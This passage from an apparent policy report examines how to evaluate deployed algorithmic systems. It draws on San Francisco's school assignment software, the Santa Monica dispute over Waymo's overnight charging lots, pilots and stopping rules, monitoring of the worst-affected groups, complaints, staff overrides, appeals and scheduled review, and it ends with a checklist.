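The designers had also assumed that, ideally, every child would get their first choice. The economist Zoë Hitzig, whom Robertson and colleagues cite, points out that this is only one view of how to allocate school places. Suppose a city has two schools with 100 places each. A hundred white families rank one school first, and a hundred Black families rank the other first. The software can give every child their first choice while completely segregating both schools, and a report that counted first choices would show a perfect score.

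By 2018 many San Francisco schools were more segregated than the neighbourhoods around them, and the Board of Education voted to replace the system. This supports the idea that a system can fail to deliver agreed values because its designers misunderstood people, but other causes probably contributed. An unusually high share of the city's children attend private schools, so a public school's pupils can differ from its neighbours under any assignment rule. Correcting parents' misunderstandings wouldn't have been enough either, because the schools would still have been heavily segregated if every family had received its first choice.

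The interviews also leave out many of the families who faced the greatest obstacles. Robertson and colleagues recruited parents through parenting groups, and all 12 who gave their details lived in a household with at least one university graduate. If these parents struggled with the process, others probably found it even harder.

The district could have tested its assumptions early using its existing records of which schools each family ranked, where the software placed the child and where the child enrolled. If children from one part of the city seldom enrol where the software places them, their rankings may not reflect what the families can manage. The district could also have published the level of segregation it expected after three years and compared it with the actual level.

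Checking results separately for different groups matters even when people like a system. Robertson and colleagues describe software that Haiyi Zhu and others built to recruit new Wikipedia editors. The community accepted it and found it helpful, but only the more experienced newcomers contributed more as a result.

### Waymo's charging lots in Santa Monica

In Santa Monica, most of the complaints came from people who lived beside the two lots on Broadway where Waymo charges and cleans its robotaxis, whether or not they used the service. The city issued permits for the lots in October 2023. Waymo says these explicitly allowed an autonomous fleet to charge there 24 hours a day, according to the Santa Monica Daily Press' *Waymo beats Santa Monica to the courthouse with surprise lawsuit*. But emails obtained by the Los Angeles Times for *Waymo's noisy Santa Monica charging stations ordered to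 close overnight* (2026) show that officials didn't realise 56 cars would be charging around the clock until residents complained. Officials may have approved the permit wording without understanding how the lots would operate.

FOX 11 Los Angeles' *Santa Monica residents, citizens group join legal fight against Waymo 'nuisance'* (2026) dates the first complaints to October 2024. But Waymo says in its lawsuit that it began using the lots that November, so the complaints may have started slightly later.

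#### The evidence on noise

The city received more than 40 complaints from at least 15 people, according to the Santa Monica Daily Press. Neighbours described cars clunking over manhole covers, staff talking loudly, and reversing cars that woke them with as many as 85 beeps in a row. Victoria Benchuk said in a sworn statement that the lot woke her five-year-old son two to four nights a week (FOX 11 Los Angeles, *Santa Monica calls Waymo charging sites a 'public nuisance'*).

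Waymo's best evidence came from the city's code enforcement staff, who measured the sound and found that it didn't break the noise ordinance, according to Santa Monica Daily Press' *Santa Monica orders Waymo to halt overnight operations at charging facilities*. Federal rules also require electric cars to make a sound when reversing. Waymo says it worked with federal regulators on software updates that cut the beeps' noise by more than 90%. It also put up barriers and plants, banned vacuuming between 9 p.m. and 7 a.m., and changed how cars moved around the lots. A December 2025 update was meant to turn off the cars' lights while they charged and to shorten queues.

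Both sides' evidence on noise can be accurate. If the 90% reduction refers to sound energy, the beeps now sound about half as loud, but dozens of them at three in the morning could still wake a light sleeper. For fewer beeps, the cars would have to reverse less often, perhaps by driving forwards through the lot.

Much of the dispute arises because the noise ordinance limits how loud the lots may be, while the neighbours care about whether they can sleep. Sleep diaries from a random sample of nearby households, kept before and after each change, would have been better evidence than the sound readings or the complaints.

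#### The lawsuits and the 2026 rulings

In November 2025 the city council voted 6–0 to demand that the lots close from 11 p.m. to 6 a.m. In December the city listed ten changes, including letting in one car at a time and keeping Waymo's cars from circulating within half a mile overnight. Waymo sued on 17 December, asking the court to declare its operations lawful. The city filed its own suit on 24 December, asking the court to declare the lots a public nuisance and stop their overnight use. According to *Court halts overnight charging operations at Waymo facilities in Santa Monica* (Hall, 2026), the city says it repeatedly offered changes short of a shutdown and Waymo declined them. Waymo says it had already made extensive efforts.

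The court had scheduled a hearing on the closure for March 2026. In April Waymo asked for more time to gather evidence, and the hearing moved to July, according to The Samohi, a school newspaper. On 27 July Judge Bradley Phillips ordered the lots to close overnight until the trial. He rejected Waymo's arguments that its permits settled the matter and that noise within the decibel limits couldn't be a nuisance. He accepted that both sides had tried to reduce the disturbance, but found the evidence didn't show they had reduced it enough, according to Santa Monica Lookout's *Waymo Can Operate Lots Overnight for Now* (2026).

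Waymo argued that closing the lots would prevent it from offering rides in Santa Monica at night, when roads are especially dangerous. Safer rides benefit passengers, who are unlikely to appear in a complaint log. But the judge found no competent evidence that Waymo couldn't use cars charged during the day. According to the Los Angeles Times, Waymo itself told the court that overnight rides were a very small share of the total. On that evidence, closing the lots would have done passengers little harm.

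The closure lasted 18 days. On 14 August the appeals court suspended the order before the city had filed its response. In September, after reading both sides' arguments, it extended the suspension until it decides the appeal. *Court Rules for Waymo in Santa Monica Legal Dispute* (Hall, 2026) describes the order as overturned, but the ruling it quotes only suspends the order. Waymo can therefore keep using the lots overnight during the appeal, and the suspension doesn't decide whether they are a nuisance.

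### Pilots and stopping rules

A *staged pilot* runs a system in one place or at low volume, then expands it if the results meet conditions set in advance. A *stopping rule* specifies which results will end or pause the pilot. Pilots are most useful for finding problems that designers haven't thought to look for.

IBTimes UK's *Driverless Electric Cars Spotted Pulling Out of Parking Spaces* reports that Waymo's cars honked repeatedly at night in a San Francisco parking lot in 2024. Engineers had programmed the cars to honk when another car reversed too close, and hadn't expected this to happen so often in the company's own crowded lot. One neighbour said the noise had woken him more times in two weeks than he had woken in the previous 20 years. Waymo issued a software update to reduce the honking.

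A small pilot might have missed the honking because it takes two cars to set it off. Five cars can form 10 pairs and 50 cars can form 1,225, so a pilot with a tenth of the fleet would have had less than 1% of the possible pairs. Before expanding, an operator should spend a few nights testing each lot with as many cars as it will eventually hold.

Stopping rules need to allow for chance. Suppose a town will stop a pilot after any week in which noise complaints exceed a threshold, and complaints would exceed it by chance in 5% of weeks. Over 12 weeks, there is a 46% chance of stopping a harmless pilot. Requiring two bad weeks in a row reduces this to less than 3%, but a harmful pilot then runs for at least another week. A single serious injury may be reason enough to stop.

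Stopping rules based on output should allow more time, because people have to learn a new routine, as the pickers did in Amazon's trial of job rotation.

A company that stops a service after a failure and announces a fix should show, before restarting, that the fix works under the conditions that caused the failure. In the opinion article *Robotaxis Mask the Symptom. Our Cities Need the Cure*, climate campaigner Hatlestad (2026) recounts that Waymo took its cars off freeways in May 2026 after they repeatedly drove into closed construction zones. Three of its cars later drove into another closure, and California's motor vehicle department banned the company from the state's freeways that November.

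Even a good pilot is likely to miss slow effects. Families may put up with a bad timetable for a term because they expect it to end, and a worker's back injury can take years to develop. Detecting such effects requires monitoring after the pilot ends.

### Monitoring the worst-hit as well as the average

An average can hide a burden that falls mostly on a few people, so an operator should also track those who are most affected. For a charging lot, this could mean reporting the number of disturbed nights among the worst-affected tenth of nearby households.

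How an operator measures the gap between groups also matters. In *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*, Moon and Guha (2026) analyse services that help people in strict order of priority, such as housing programmes for homeless people. They show mathematically that the gap between groups can grow as places become scarcer, even if staff treat everyone in the same category equally.

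Suppose 100 people from group X and 100 from group Y apply for housing. Staff put 40 people in the most urgent category, of whom 38 are from X and two are from Y. The middle category has 42 people from X and 38 from Y, and the least urgent has 20 from X and 60 from Y. Places go to the most urgent category first, and people within a category have equal chances:

| Places available | People housed from X | People housed from Y | Difference | Ratio |
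|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 | 90 | 70 | 20 | 1.3 |
| 120 | 80 | 40 | 40 | 2.0 |
| 80 | 59 | 21 | 38 | 2.8 |
| 40 | 38 | 2 | 36 | 19.0 |

When the number of places falls from 120 to 40, the difference between the groups' chances of getting a place shrinks slightly, but a person from X goes from twice as likely to get one to 19 times as likely. An agency that reported only the difference would conclude that little had changed. If the agency gave each group a fixed share of the places, the ratio of their chances would stay the same as places became scarcer, as long as no group had more places than people.

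The gap doesn't prove that the ranking is unfair, because people in group X may have more urgent needs. But a priority order that officials chose for 160 places can have very different consequences with 40, so they should check it again after a budget cut.

Monitoring can also make a useless correction look effective. The ten streets with the most noise in January will usually be quieter in February even if nobody does anything, because January was unusually noisy on some of them. The operator should compare streets where it made a change with similarly noisy streets where it didn't.

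Outsiders can't do any of this without data. Waymo reports to California's utilities commission on where its cars stop away from the kerb, how long they block the road and where they charge, but Hatlestad says the company has redacted these details from the public version. There are reasonable grounds for hiding the exact start and end of a passenger's trip, but they don't apply to a monthly count of empty cars on each street, which would be enough to show which streets bear the most traffic.

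### Who complains and who does not

Complaints can reveal harms that no sensor was set up to detect. Someone measuring sound levels in Santa Monica might not have thought to record staff conversations or cars clunking over manhole covers. But complaints are poor evidence of how many people are affected. Some people don't know where to complain, and tenants may fear trouble with a landlord. Others complain once, see no change and give up.

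Waymo says the complaints came mostly from "specific individuals". The city's figures partly support this, since about 15 people made more than 40 complaints, or nearly three each. But only a limited number of people live beside a charging lot, and those it affects most have the most reason to keep complaining. Waymo also blames one resident for about 15% of the congestion incidents. If that is true, it is a reason to discount those incidents, but not Benchuk's account of her son's sleep.

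A fall in complaints is just as hard to interpret. According to Waymo's lawsuit, the city confirmed in September 2025 that noise complaints had "subsided", but two months later the council voted unanimously to close the lots overnight. The software changes may have helped for a while, or residents may have grown tired of reporting the noise. Calling people who had complained earlier would have helped the city find out which.

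Comparing complaints made through separate channels can give a rough idea of how many are missing. Suppose 15 people complain to the city and 12 to the company, and six people are on both lists. The city's list contains half of the people who complained to the company. If it also contains about half of everyone willing to complain, there are about 30 such people, though only 21 appear on at least one list. The true number is probably higher, because persistent complainers tend to use every channel.

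This method still misses people who would never complain to anyone, as does Amazon's count of customer inquiries about drones. An operator needs to survey a random sample of neighbours to learn about these people.

### What staff overrides show

Staff who use a system every day may notice its mistakes first. Many organisations let them override it, and regulators often treat this as a safeguard. But overrides can also defeat the values the system is supposed to serve.

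*Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making* (Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues, 2024) considers an employment agency whose software recommends which job seekers should get training. Senior officials choose software that reflects their goals, such as reducing unemployment among women, and caseworkers make the final decisions. The paper shows that officials can choose the wrong software if they ignore what caseworkers will do with its recommendations. In tests on a standard dataset, even a limited number of overrides by caseworkers had a significant effect.

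Even a low limit on how many decisions caseworkers may change can allow a large effect, because places are scarce. Suppose 1,000 people apply for 100 training places, and the software gives 50 of them to women. Caseworkers may change 5% of the 1,000 decisions, which is 50. Moving a place from one person to another changes two decisions, so they can move 25 places. If they move all 25 from women to men, they halve the number of women in training.

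An override is evidence about values only if someone knows the reason for it. A dispatcher at 412 Food Rescue might reject the software's first recommendation because that pantry's refrigerator is broken, because the drive seems too long for the volunteer, or because another pantry is easier to reach by phone. The charity should correct its data in the first case, reconsider the weight on distance in the second, and leave the software alone in the third.

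It helps to ask dispatchers for a brief reason when they override a recommendation, and to check whether different dispatchers override the same ones. If they all do, the software may lack a fact they know. But agreement doesn't prove the weights are wrong, since the dispatchers may share a convenient habit, as they seem to have done before the charity had the software.

If staff rarely override the software, that doesn't prove they agree with it. Tschiatschek and colleagues cite an experiment in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's recommendation, whether or not it was correct. Staff may also fear blame if they reject a recommendation and something goes wrong. Managers could ask staff to decide a small random sample of cases before seeing the software's answers, then compare those answers with the staff's decisions.

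### Appeals

An appeal lets an affected person ask someone with authority to reconsider a decision. Boston's timetable had no such process. Appeals are a good way to find factual errors and unusual circumstances, such as a bus stop that a disabled child can't reach. They also show when a rule needs to change. If most of the parents who win their appeals give the same reason, the district should revise the timetable instead of making each family appeal.

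Appeals miss people who don't know they can appeal or don't have the time. They also work badly for bystanders such as a charging lot's neighbours, who, unlike a family given a school place for its child, receive no decision to contest. The neighbours in Santa Monica depended on the city to take their case to court and waited about 20 months from the lots' opening to the judge's order.

Whether the system keeps running during an appeal may matter as much as the final decision. The operator can benefit from delay if it keeps running, while opponents can benefit from a weak case if it stops. People living near the two lots in Santa Monica have experienced both within a few weeks. A partial restriction might be fairer, such as closing only the lot nearer to bedrooms at night, as long as this doesn't just move the noise to another alley.

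### Scheduled review

Weights and limits go out of date, so an operator should set a date to repeat the elicitation and recalculate the trade-off curve, and should do this sooner if budgets, capacity or traffic change sharply.

Setting a review date may not be enough, since Boston promised to rotate its school start times and didn't. Chicago's delivery robot trial has a stronger safeguard because it ends unless the City Council extends it. When permission expires by default, the operator has a reason to make sure the review takes place.

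However, few companies would build a charging lot if they might lose permission to use it a year later. A city could approve the site for many years but the overnight hours for only one. This would protect most of the investment while keeping the most disputed part open to change. Santa Monica has since adopted rules for fleet charging near homes, according to the City of Santa Monica's *Court grants City's request for preliminary injunction pausing overnight operations* (2026). Such rules are easiest to apply to lots that have not been built yet.

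Reviews can also miss people who have left. If the residents most disturbed by a lot's noise move away, a later survey will find a more tolerant neighbourhood even though the lot is no quieter. Reviewers should try to contact former residents and ask why they moved.

### A checklist

- Does the operator measure the result people wanted, as well as the quantity the software optimises? School assignment software can give every child their first choice and still segregate the schools.
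- Has anyone checked the assumptions about how people behave? San Francisco's designers expected parents to understand the process and rank schools truthfully, but many tried to game it.
- Does meeting the legal limit solve the problem? Waymo's lots complied with the noise ordinance while neighbours reported being unable to sleep.
- Did the pilot reach normal working density? Waymo hadn't expected its cars to honk so often in a crowded lot.
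- Has the operator tested a fix before resuming? Waymo's cars drove into another closed construction zone after the company had responded to earlier cases.
- Do the reports show the worst-hit people and compare groups by both difference and ratio? In the housing example, the difference shrank while the ratio rose from 2 to 19.
- Has someone asked people who don't complain, or who have stopped? Santa Monica's council voted to close the lots overnight two months after the city noted that complaints had subsided.
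- Do staff give reasons for overrides, and does anyone check their combined effect? In the training example, changing 5% of decisions could halve the number of places for women.
- Can bystanders get a prompt decision, and is it clear what happens while they wait? Santa Monica's neighbours waited about 20 months for an order that lasted 18 days.
- Does permission expire unless someone reviews the results? San Francisco's board took seven years to vote to replace its assignment system.
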